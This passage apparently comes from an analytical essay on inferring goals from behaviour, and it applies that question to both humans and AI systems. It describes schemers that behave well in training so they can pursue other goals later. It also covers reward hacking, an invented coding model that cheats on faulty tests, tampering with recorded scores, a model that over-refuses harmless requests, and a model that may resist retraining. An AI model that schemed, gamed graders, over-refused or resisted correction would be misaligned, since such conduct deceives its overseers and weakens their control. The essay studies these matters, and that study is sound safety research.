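- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, and behave well in training so that they can pursue it later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as writing the expected test answers into the code and flattering the user.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can each produce the most strongly selected behaviour, so they would have the same g in training tasks. The combined score would then rank a fitness-seeker or a schemer above a kludge, because a single goal is shorter to describe than a collection of goals. That ranking would be reasonable only if training is also more likely to produce simpler goals.

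Redwood Research thinks training might produce fitness-seekers, but considers this far from certain. It suggests that training could favor fitness-seekers over schemers because a schemer needs extra reasoning to connect its long-term goal with doing well now. The part of a schemer that checks whether to stop cooperating may also weaken if training never calls for it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a related distinction between models that want to do well in training for its own sake and models that want to do well as a means to something else.

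The inference rule can't take this reason into account, because K(U) leaves out the schemer's extra step, just as it left out the hedonist's extra beliefs. If "gain long-run power" is as short as "get reward", the rule assigns them equal probability until it is applied to a world where they lead to different behaviour.

Redwood Research describes one way to create such a world, which it calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer a model complete control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward now should accept, even if that means the developers never deploy it, while a model that wants to influence deployment should refuse.

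Refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has the goal its designers intended. A model may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer, and if developers train models not to accept, the models may learn only to disbelieve it. The same ambiguity between beliefs and desires made the man with the sandbags hard to interpret.

The same caution applies to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that current AIs do this often, and that people tend to confuse the behaviour with the motive. A model that memorizes test answers may want reward, want to look successful, or just have picked up the habit. A capable model that wanted reward would look for new ways to get it whenever its circumstances changed, while a model with only the habit would be much less likely to invent one.

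### Evolution and training

Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the argument that selecting models for reward must produce models that pursue reward. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but many of them use contraception, so the conclusion doesn't follow from selection alone. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

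The comparison with evolution is weaker support for predicting that models won't want reward. For most of human history nobody had heard of genes, so no one could form the goal of spreading them. But language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning and can often guess how a grader works. In Rayo and Robson's model, people evolve a liking for fat because selection reflects information about fat that they lack. A language model that can work out what earns a high score has less need for such built-in likings.

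Evolution also acts on genomes, and each brain then does most of its learning during a single life, whereas training directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Training might be more like how a person learns from the rewards her brain produces. Turner makes this comparison too, and argues that people learn to care about things like dogs, and avoid tampering with their reward circuits because it would change what they care about. Against this, he thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

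Evolution also differs from AI training because no designer wanted humans to be reproductively fit. An AI system can go wrong because the grader doesn't reward what the designers want, or because the model doesn't learn to pursue what the grader rewards. Only the second failure has a counterpart in evolution. It was also the only failure in CoinRun, where the reward was correct.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment. The author expects culture to affect AI systems too, once they can remember more and communicate better with one another. The author also regrets not saying more clearly that the original model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives. If so, a goal inferred from behaviour at the end of training could soon be out of date.

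### Scoring a model that sometimes cheats

In an invented example, a coding model attempts 100 tasks. Honest work passes the tests on 80 of them. The other 20 have a faulty test that can only be passed with a shortcut, such as returning memorized answers. The model works honestly on all 80 ordinary tasks. On the 20 faulty ones, it takes the shortcut 15 times and reports the fault five times. The baseline policies have the same programming skill, but on every task they choose at random, with equal probability, between honest work and a shortcut.

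The scores depend on whether shortcuts would have worked on the ordinary tasks. If hidden tests would have caught the shortcuts, honest work was the only way to pass. If the shortcuts would have worked, every baseline policy also passes all 80 tasks, so the model gets no credit for passing them. The description lengths are again invented.

| Goal | K(U), bits | g if ordinary shortcuts fail | Combined score | g if ordinary shortcuts pass | Combined score |
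|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recorded score | 20 | 73.8 | 53.8 | 5.6 | −14.4 |
| Tests pass | 25 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 5.6 | −19.4 |
| Working software | 60 | 41.9 | −18.1 | 41.9 | −18.1 |
| Working software, but cheat on faulty tests | 75 | 73.8 | −1.2 | 73.8 | −1.2 |

The same behavior suggests different goals depending on whether ordinary shortcuts would have passed the tests. The model looks like it cares only about its score if those shortcuts would have failed. But if they would have passed, a model that cared only about its score would have had no reason to do so much honest work, so it looks like an honest programmer with a bad habit. An observer therefore has to run the shortcuts the model didn't take, and may also need to know whether the model expected hidden tests, which the rule doesn't consider.

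Suppose we add ten tasks on which no code can pass the tests but the model could edit its recorded score. The model never edits it, while baseline policies do so with probability 1/2. If ordinary shortcuts fail, g for the goal of a high recorded score drops from 73.8 to 49.7 bits. The score for the goal "tests pass" doesn't change, so that goal becomes the better explanation by 19 bits.

Requests that nobody grades have an even larger effect. Suppose 100 ungraded requests are added to the original 100 tasks, and the model works honestly on all of these requests although it could have been careless. The scores of the two goals that refer to the grader do not rise. "Working software, but cheat on faulty tests" now has a g of 168.7 bits and a combined score of 93.7, the highest of the four. The combined score of plain "working software" rises to 66.2, which is also higher than that of either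 goal that refers to the grader.

The rule can also distinguish an honest model from one whose goal is a high score. If the model had reported all 20 faulty tests, "working software" would have scored 100 − 60 = 40, and "high recorded score" at most 10.7. But the rule may not distinguish them if the environment distribution contains only ordinary graded tasks. With only the 80 ordinary tasks, and shortcuts that fail, all four goals get 80 bits for performance, so the shortest goal scores highest.

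For the cheating model, "tests pass" may simply be accurate, as "move right" was for the CoinRun agent.

### Recovering rewards from what models write

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They train a model with a known reward, then try to reconstruct that reward from the model's responses.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) studied two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that RLHF had made less toxic. It looked for a reward that ranked non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. The rewards it found classified sentences correctly 84.15% of the time for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. When the RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing.

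These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The researchers also supplied the relevant distinction in advance by training their reconstruction on sentences already sorted into 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic ones.

The recovered rewards worked in training. The smaller model's chance of producing toxic output was 12.38% before RLHF, 6.71% after RLHF with the original reward, and 6.15% after RLHF with a good recovered reward. But several different rewards classified sentences about equally well. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

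Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared reconstructions with the actual training rewards. They used Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and five different reward models. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for straying from the original model. If training finds the best policy under that penalty, the probability of a response y to a prompt x becomes

π_after(y | x) ∝ π_before(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β).

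The reward can then be inferred from how much training changed each response's probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes one response four times as likely and another half as likely. The first response's reward must be higher than the second's by 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. In practice, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four responses by the original model.

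The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones, and the two ranked the same response higher in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards performed almost as well as the originals, with GPT-4 preferring their answers in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons.

These are good results, and they suggest that a model's behaviour contains a lot of information about its training reward, including the reward's mistakes. In one experiment, a model trained with an over-cautious reward refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Beigi and colleagues broke the reconstructed reward into parts, found those linked to stock refusals and hedging, and penalized them in further training. The model's refusal rate then fell to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose from 89.8% to 91.2% on harmful ones.

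Finding the faulty parts typically required 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking. The responses showed what training had rewarded, but people had to judge that some of it was wrong. Their labels serve as normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore infer a probability distribution over rewards. They start with a broad distribution and narrow it in rounds, using pairs of responses from a model before and after training. If the distribution widens, the new evidence may conflict with the old, or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts, which should make a sound reward estimate less certain but makes one that has learned a shortcut overconfident.

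None of these methods tests the preference for short goals. The prior used by Bou and colleagues favours small numerical weights, and Beigi and colleagues got little improvement from reward networks with more than about 100 million parameters. Writing out a network of that size at 16 bits per parameter takes about 1.6 billion bits, while a goal that refers to the grader needs only a small fraction of that length.

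The methods also can't distinguish "tests pass" from "high recorded score", because they score only text. In text, writing what the grader rates highly and making the grader report a high number are the same goal. To separate them, researchers would have to include situations in which a model can tamper with the report. The methods also use a narrower baseline than the combined score does, the model before reinforcement learning instead of a random policy. The recovered reward therefore describes what the last stage of training added and leaves out any tendencies the model already had.

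### The network and its persona

A language model can write as a patient tutor or as the villain of a play. Developers train it to answer mostly as one character, often a helpful assistant, called its *persona*. People who ask what a language model wants usually mean what the persona wants.

An observer could find a goal that fits the network perfectly and learn almost nothing about the assistant persona. Some function of the network's weights and activations (the numbers that pass between its units) is probably highest exactly when the network computes what it does compute, which would make the network an ideal maximizer of that function. But the function isn't defined in terms of users, tests or scores, so the observer couldn't tell from it whether the assistant would cheat.

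If the function is about as long as the weights, it is another version of "do exactly what this agent does". Suppose a network has seven billion 16-bit parameters, or 112 billion bits in total, and always outputs its top-ranked word from a vocabulary of 32,768. With a uniform baseline, g would exceed 112 billion bits after about 7.5 billion words, but weighting the baseline by simplicity prevents this.

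A much shorter function that came close to fitting the network would be harder to dismiss. It would be a real discovery about how the network works and would deserve its high combined score. But an observer might still have to run the model through an entire task to learn whether it would edit its own score. The rule uses a function's success at compressing behaviour as evidence that it explains what someone wants, although these are different achievements.

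The observer could allow only goals about things outside the network, such as users, files and the grader's record. This keeps the four candidates and excludes functions of weights and activations. It also adds an assumption about what a goal can be, and it would exclude the true goal of a model that cared about its own weights, perhaps because it didn't want anyone to retrain it. Kosoy's physicalist theory might instead treat the persona as a separate computation that the network runs, but nobody has applied the theory to a language model in this way.

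The online post *From personas to intentions* describes *inverse constitution learning*, an approach that starts with the persona. The name refers to the written constitutions that some developers use to state how a model should behave. Researchers would use a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal processing to try to reconstruct the principles it actually follows.

Principles in plain English are easier to check than a function of activations, but their length lowers their combined score. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, or fewer if compressed. If the model followed the page perfectly, and the choices that tested it added nothing to g for "high recorded score", the page would need about 24,000 yes-or-no choices to match that goal's combined score. Developers could run that many automatically if they could think of enough situations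 in which following the principles would not also earn a high score.

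## Whether a wrong attribution defeats value learning

Suppose developers used the inference rule to decide what a powerful AI should do for someone. The argument that this would end badly has three premises:

1. The rule attributes to a person the goal with the highest combined score.
2. For humans, the goal with the highest combined score is not their reflective values.
3. An AI that strongly maximized the attributed goal would produce outcomes that people reject.

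Anyone who wants to use the rule safely has to either show that one of these premises is false or build an AI that uses the rule differently.

### Acting on several goals at once

The rule gives every goal a probability, so an AI doesn't have to act only on the most probable one. Suppose an AI is choosing what to do for Ruth. It considers two possible goals, her pleasure and her reflective values. It can either stimulate the pleasure circuits in her brain for the rest of her life or help her with her ordinary plans.

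| AI's action | Value if her goal is pleasure | Value if her goal is her reflective values |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulate her brain for life | 100 | −1,000 |
| Help with her ordinary plans | 10 | 10 |

If the pleasure goal leads by one bit, it is twice as probable as the other goal, and stimulation has an expected value of −267. If it leads by three bits, the expected value is −22. In both cases the AI helps with her plans. But if the pleasure goal leads by four bits, the odds are 16 to 1, the expected value of stimulation is 35, and the AI stimulates her brain.

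Weighing several goals therefore helps when their scores are close or the possible harm is very large. Marta's two goals were about three bits apart, so an AI would leave her on her bicycle if spoiling a ride she wanted were more than nine times as bad as letting her arrive late. In the 100-choice example, performance separated the goals by 43 bits. If the pleasure goal led by that much, the AI would hold back only if stimulation were worth less than about −790 trillion under Ruth's reflective values.

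These values also assume a common scale for the two goals, which the rule doesn't provide. Multiplying a utility function by a huge number doesn't change what it recommends, and a program can specify a huge number in a few bits. An AI that averaged over goals would therefore give the most influence to those with the largest multipliers. Developers could instead make every goal run from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best. With only two actions available, the AI would then stimulate Ruth's brain as soon as the pleasure goal was more probable than not, because the new scale doesn't reflect how bad stimulation might be.

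*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a way of combining the interests of possible users that doesn't depend on scale. After choosing a policy, the AI works out a bargain between the users in its different hypotheses by looking for the policy that maximizes the product of their gains. One could extend this to several possible goals of a single user. But the fallback is the policy already chosen, and the bargain can't leave any party worse off than that policy would. If the AI had settled on stimulation because pleasure had nearly all the weight, the bargain could not reverse that decision.

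Another option is to choose the action with the best worst case, as infra-Bayesian agents do. The AI would then help with Ruth's plans however improbable it thought her reflective values were, as long as it still counted them as a possible goal. If it ignored goals more than ten bits behind the leading goal, a 43-bit gap would exclude her values. If it ignored no goals, every action would be terrible for some goal, and it would have little basis for choosing. The online post *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* also points out that the theory's caution relies on utility scores, so it isn't obvious how to apply it when the utility function is very uncertain.

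*Quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits the damage even if the wrong goal has all the weight. The AI picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. Suppose the AI picks from the best 1% of the plans a person might come up with, and one in a million of all those plans is as drastic as stimulating Ruth's brain. The chance of a drastic plan is then at most one in 10,000. But the AI usually does no better than a very good ordinary plan, and the risk adds up over thousands of choices.

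### Reflection as behaviour

Ruth would refuse the stimulation if anyone offered it, and Kosoy's protocol counts this refusal as evidence even if nobody ever makes the offer. Kosoy also suspects that a later version of her measure would treat part of a person's inner life as actions and observations. In that version, an agent can run computations and observe their results, much as it acts on the outside world and observes what happens, so thinking something over would be part of a person's behaviour.

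However, the performance score counts only what a policy achieves. If Paul lies awake wishing he could quit and then smokes in the morning, the wish doesn't improve his health, so it adds nothing to g for the goal of health. Reflection raises the score only when it changes what happens.

Suppose the observer also includes situations in which Paul decides a day ahead whether he will be able to get cigarettes, and can't reverse the decision. He decides against cigarettes 95% of the time. The last column adds 1,000 of these decisions to the 1,000 ordinary choices he makes in ten weeks.

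| Goal | K(U), bits | Combined score, ordinary choices only | Combined score with day-ahead decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get nicotine | 20 | 194 | −20 |
| Be healthy | 40 | −40 | 145 |
| Get nicotine, otherwise be healthy | 55 | 228 | −55 |

"Be healthy" now wins easily. But with fewer than about 440 day-ahead decisions, the goal that mixes smoking and health would still fit more of Paul's choices than "be healthy". The result depends on how much weight the observer gives to situations in which Paul can act on what he thinks.

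Somebody also has to decide which situations count as reflection. Paul might choose differently after reading about lung cancer than after an evening with friends who smoke. The post *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises this problem for any attempt to model people's values and then let the models develop, because someone needs a basis for choosing where the process starts and how it proceeds.

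### Mistakes and stable conflicts

Kosoy thinks people can behave irrationally and still have a utility function. She suspects that much of the research on irrationality wouldn't replicate. She also argues that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational, and that they change what they do when they learn about it, unless the matter is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore attributes irrational behaviour to limited computing power or information, to errors that would vanish in the limit her theory describes, or to noise that isn't part of a person's thinking.

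This is convincing for someone who misreads a label, or who stops buying extended warranties once she learns how rarely they pay out. It fits Paul less well, because he has known for years that smoking is bad for him, and the matter isn't minor. His craving is regular enough to predict, and the rule tends to include regular mistakes in the goal it infers, so treating the craving as noise from outside his thinking would probably not keep it out of the goal.

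Kosoy also considers that a person may consist of several agents, or have preferences that change over time. She says the framework may need extending to cover such cases. Alternatively, the agents may behave as one because of *superrationality*, which means cooperating because each expects the others to reason in the same way. If Paul's successive selves did this, today's Paul might refuse a cigarette because he expected tomorrow's Paul to refuse for the same reason. Since he smokes, his selves may instead have compromised, but then the combined agent's goal includes some cigarettes, and Paul might not endorse that goal.

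*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes a similar approach in welfare economics, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The paper argues that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Suppose a woman always buys whichever of two coats she tries on first. Without the influence of the order, she might have no preference between them.

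Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values can't be measured against one another. A man choosing between a career abroad and living near his elderly parents may have no rate at which he would trade one for the other until he works one out, but the rule would attribute a rate to him anyway.

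Kosoy's main defence of treating humans as agents is that alignment is a question about values, so anyone who asks whether an AI is safe or aligned already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. She compares this assumption to the concept of the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

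The comparison works for the sun because every sensible way of deciding which particles belong to it puts the centre in almost the same place. But sensible ways of inferring a goal from Paul's behaviour can give different answers about whether he should have cigarettes. Kosoy's argument is a good reason to look for people's values, but it doesn't show that the rule would find them.

### A short description of reflective values

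The commenter under *PreDCA* who compared two kinds of happiness expected the kind a wiser person would want to have a longer description. The description would clearly be longer if it had to list everything the person cares about, but it can refer to the person instead.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a description of this kind, namely what a person would want if she were fully informed, had weighed every argument, and understood and controlled herself perfectly. A program could locate Ruth's brain, work out what she would conclude under those conditions, and score histories accordingly.

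A program for her pleasure also has to locate her brain. Suppose that locating it takes 1,000 bits in each case, identifying pleasure takes another 200, and specifying the process of reflection takes another 1,000. Her reflective values then need 800 more bits than her pleasure, however many things she cares about. If 95% of her choices fit her reflective values and 80% fit pleasure, about 1,800 choices would offset those 800 bits with a coin-tossing baseline.

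It is harder to judge how well people's conduct serves their reflective values. Ruth would probably still endorse most of what she does in a day, such as going to work, paying bills and phoning her sister, but much of this also serves her pleasure. People who give in secret or take electric shocks to spare a stranger probably serve their reflective values better than they serve approval or pleasure. Smokers who want to quit and people who avoid finding out whom they are hurting probably serve their reflective values less well.

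Reflection can also widen the gap between values and conduct. Suppose Nadia gives away 2% of her income but would conclude, after years of careful thought, that she should give half. Her present conduct serves that conclusion poorly. The more a person would change her mind, the harder it is for the rule to find the values she would end up with.

This may sometimes be an advantage. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says he is wary of methods that look only for self-consistent values, because a person could move arbitrarily far from her starting point before reaching them. He wants the result to be consistent and still fairly close to where the person began. The performance score favours such results because it is low for ideals that have little to do with how someone lives.

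But there are many kinds of reflection. Ruth could think for a day or a thousand years, guided by a priest or an economist. The programs for these versions of her might be about equally short, and the rule would then choose whichever one her conduct happened to serve best. Armstrong notes that people can learn different preferences depending on the order in which they receive information. The rule might not choose the version of herself that Ruth would trust most.

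### What the repairs give up

Developers could measure description length in human concepts instead of computer instructions. A language with short words for friendship and promises would shorten the description of what people value. But pleasure and approval are human concepts too, so they would also have short descriptions, and the choice of vocabulary would partly determine which values are inferred. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* would draw on evolutionary theory, which could make it harder to distinguish what people want from what would spread their genes.

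Psychology could also provide a better model of mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a list of known biases may leave out important ones, and that an AI can't reliably learn people's biases without some prior constraint on what mistakes they make. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources. For example, a shopper who takes the first decent jar of jam she sees is saving effort, so an observer needn't conclude that she loves that brand. This assumption is less useful for mistakes that save no effort, such as Paul's occasional two-kilometre walks at midnight to buy cigarettes.

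Changing the weight on description length risks removing Marta's bicycle rides along with Paul's cigarettes. Testing simple agents with known goals, as the 2022 proposal suggested, wouldn't settle which weight to use. Simple agents have no reflective values, so these tests would find the weight that best recovers the goals agents pursue, which might not be the best weight for recovering the goals people endorse.

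Armstrong adds explicit normative assumptions. The online post *Normative assumptions* tries out the assumption that people are always right about what they regret. Suppose someone avoids a sword. She may be rational and dislike swords, or she may want the sword and be systematically bad at getting what she wants. If she says she wishes she had it, the assumption favours the second explanation. If her actions consistently match what she says, it favours the first. Someone could still claim that she is rational when she acts and irrational when she speaks, or the reverse, but such explanations are more complex, so the preference for short descriptions can now help, especially if researchers repeat the experiment in different forms.

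For Paul, this would mean giving weight to what he says. After ten weeks of ordinary choices, the goal that mixes smoking and health leads "be healthy" by 268 bits. Suppose he says 50 times during those weeks that he would rather be healthy than smoke. To close the gap, each statement would have to count for about 5.4 bits, so the observer would have to assume he is about 40 times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false.

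This relies heavily on what people say about a habit many are ashamed of. A second post, also called *Normative assumptions*, acknowledges that people lie, mislead and have biases, so their opinions are not a reliable guide to their values. Relying on statements could also strengthen the case that a person's goal is approval, because people often say what their listeners want to hear.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two ways this approach could turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases teach an AI roughly what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalize. The AI treats a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict, and it makes large errors wherever people haven't provided labels.

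Armstrong is pessimistic because some biases resemble preferences more closely than they resemble other biases. He argues that *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's judgement, is formally very close to a taste. For example, a person might offer more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number. Moral concern about purity similarly reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A more intelligent AI would not solve the problem if biases and preferences are poorly separated categories. Language models can now discuss biases and preferences fluently, which makes the optimistic scenario more plausible, but this doesn't settle cases on which people disagree.

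A commenter under Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should influence both, while many biases affect them differently. For example, people give less weight to the future when they act than when they say what they would prefer. Paul's smoking would show up as a difference between the two. The method would still need some assumptions about which differences are biases, because approval is also biased.

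In the podcast interview, Armstrong looks for preferences in the judgements people make when they imagine outcomes. Someone planning to see a film might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer the first. This is a *partial preference*, because it covers only a small part of the world. The AI would combine many of these using default rules, which the person's views about her own preferences can override. Armstrong would not let her veto the final result, since some of her preferences may depend on false beliefs. His approach gives up on inferring goals from behaviour alone and requires many choices about how to combine preferences, but people can see and debate those choices.

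### What each wrong goal would lead to

An AI that maximized Ruth's genetic fitness might collect her cells, produce as many of her descendants as it could in artificial wombs, and have no further use for her. One that maximized her pleasure would have to keep her brain working, but it would value her son only for his effect on how she felt. One that maximized other people's approval of her might deceive or drug the people around her, so they would suffer much of the harm.

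Almost everyone would reject these uses of fitness and approval. Pleasure is less clear, because about half of people said they would take a pill with effects like those of Nozick's machine. An AI that inferred that their goal was pleasure might not be far wrong, although someone who would take the pill might still want her children to be safe afterward.

People partly value things that spread their genes, such as having children. The online post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* claims that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. It acknowledges that this is more controversial than the claim that people trade fitness off against other values.

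Even a goal that is nearly right can lead to a bad outcome if an AI maximizes it strongly. Suppose an AI learns that Ruth wants her son to be safe, but not that she wants him to be free. If he has a 90% chance of being safe at sea and a 99.9% chance in a locked room, the AI locks him up. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are complex and difficult to specify, which makes such omissions likely. Some omissions are harmless, though, such as leaving out Paul's tendency to misread labels, because he doesn't value it.

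Kosoy's safeguards don't prevent these outcomes. Because the AI infers the goal from the user's past, it has no reason to change what the user wants, but if it has already inferred that she wants pleasure, it has a strong reason to change her brain. Kosoy also considers it an advantage that the AI in her protocol pursues goals in the world directly, without limits on its methods or the size of its impact. The protocol therefore depends heavily on inferring the right goal.

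Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than maximize a person's inferred preferences. The people with a stake in the assistant would negotiate and agree on those standards. Such an assistant could wrongly believe that Ruth wanted only pleasure and still ask before doing anything to her brain. It would probably do less for her than an AI that had inferred her values correctly and had no such limits.

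### When the agent is an AI system

For a coding model, "get a high recorded score" may be a correct attribution, as "move right" was for the CoinRun agent. But developers don't want the model to get a high score for its own sake. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an online post, distinguishes two reasons for attributing goals. Taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* means treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Taking the *preference stance* means attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them. Developers who oversee an AI system mainly need to predict its behavior.

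An unflattering attribution is useful to developers if it is correct. If a model's goal is a high score, they can keep it away from the grader's records and check its claims about its own work. They can take these precautions without being sure of its goal. Suppose checking the records reliably prevents an edit that would be 100 times as bad as the burden of checking. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an edit is above 1%, even if the model's most probable goal is to write working software. If the attribution is wrong, developers may waste time watching an honest model, but they won't have given a powerful AI the wrong goal to maximize.

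The attribution would harm value learning if an AI mistook another AI for its user. Kosoy warns that the room where the AI starts running must not contain any agents besides the user. That condition could be hard to meet if the AI worked mainly with other AI systems, which might read all its output and reply within milliseconds, while the person in charge read a summary an hour later. Under Kosoy's causal test, one of those systems might look more like the user than the person does. The AI could then correctly infer that this system was pursuing a high recorded score, and start maximizing that score itself. Because the test uses the AI's early history, developers could reduce the risk by letting it interact only with the intended user at first.
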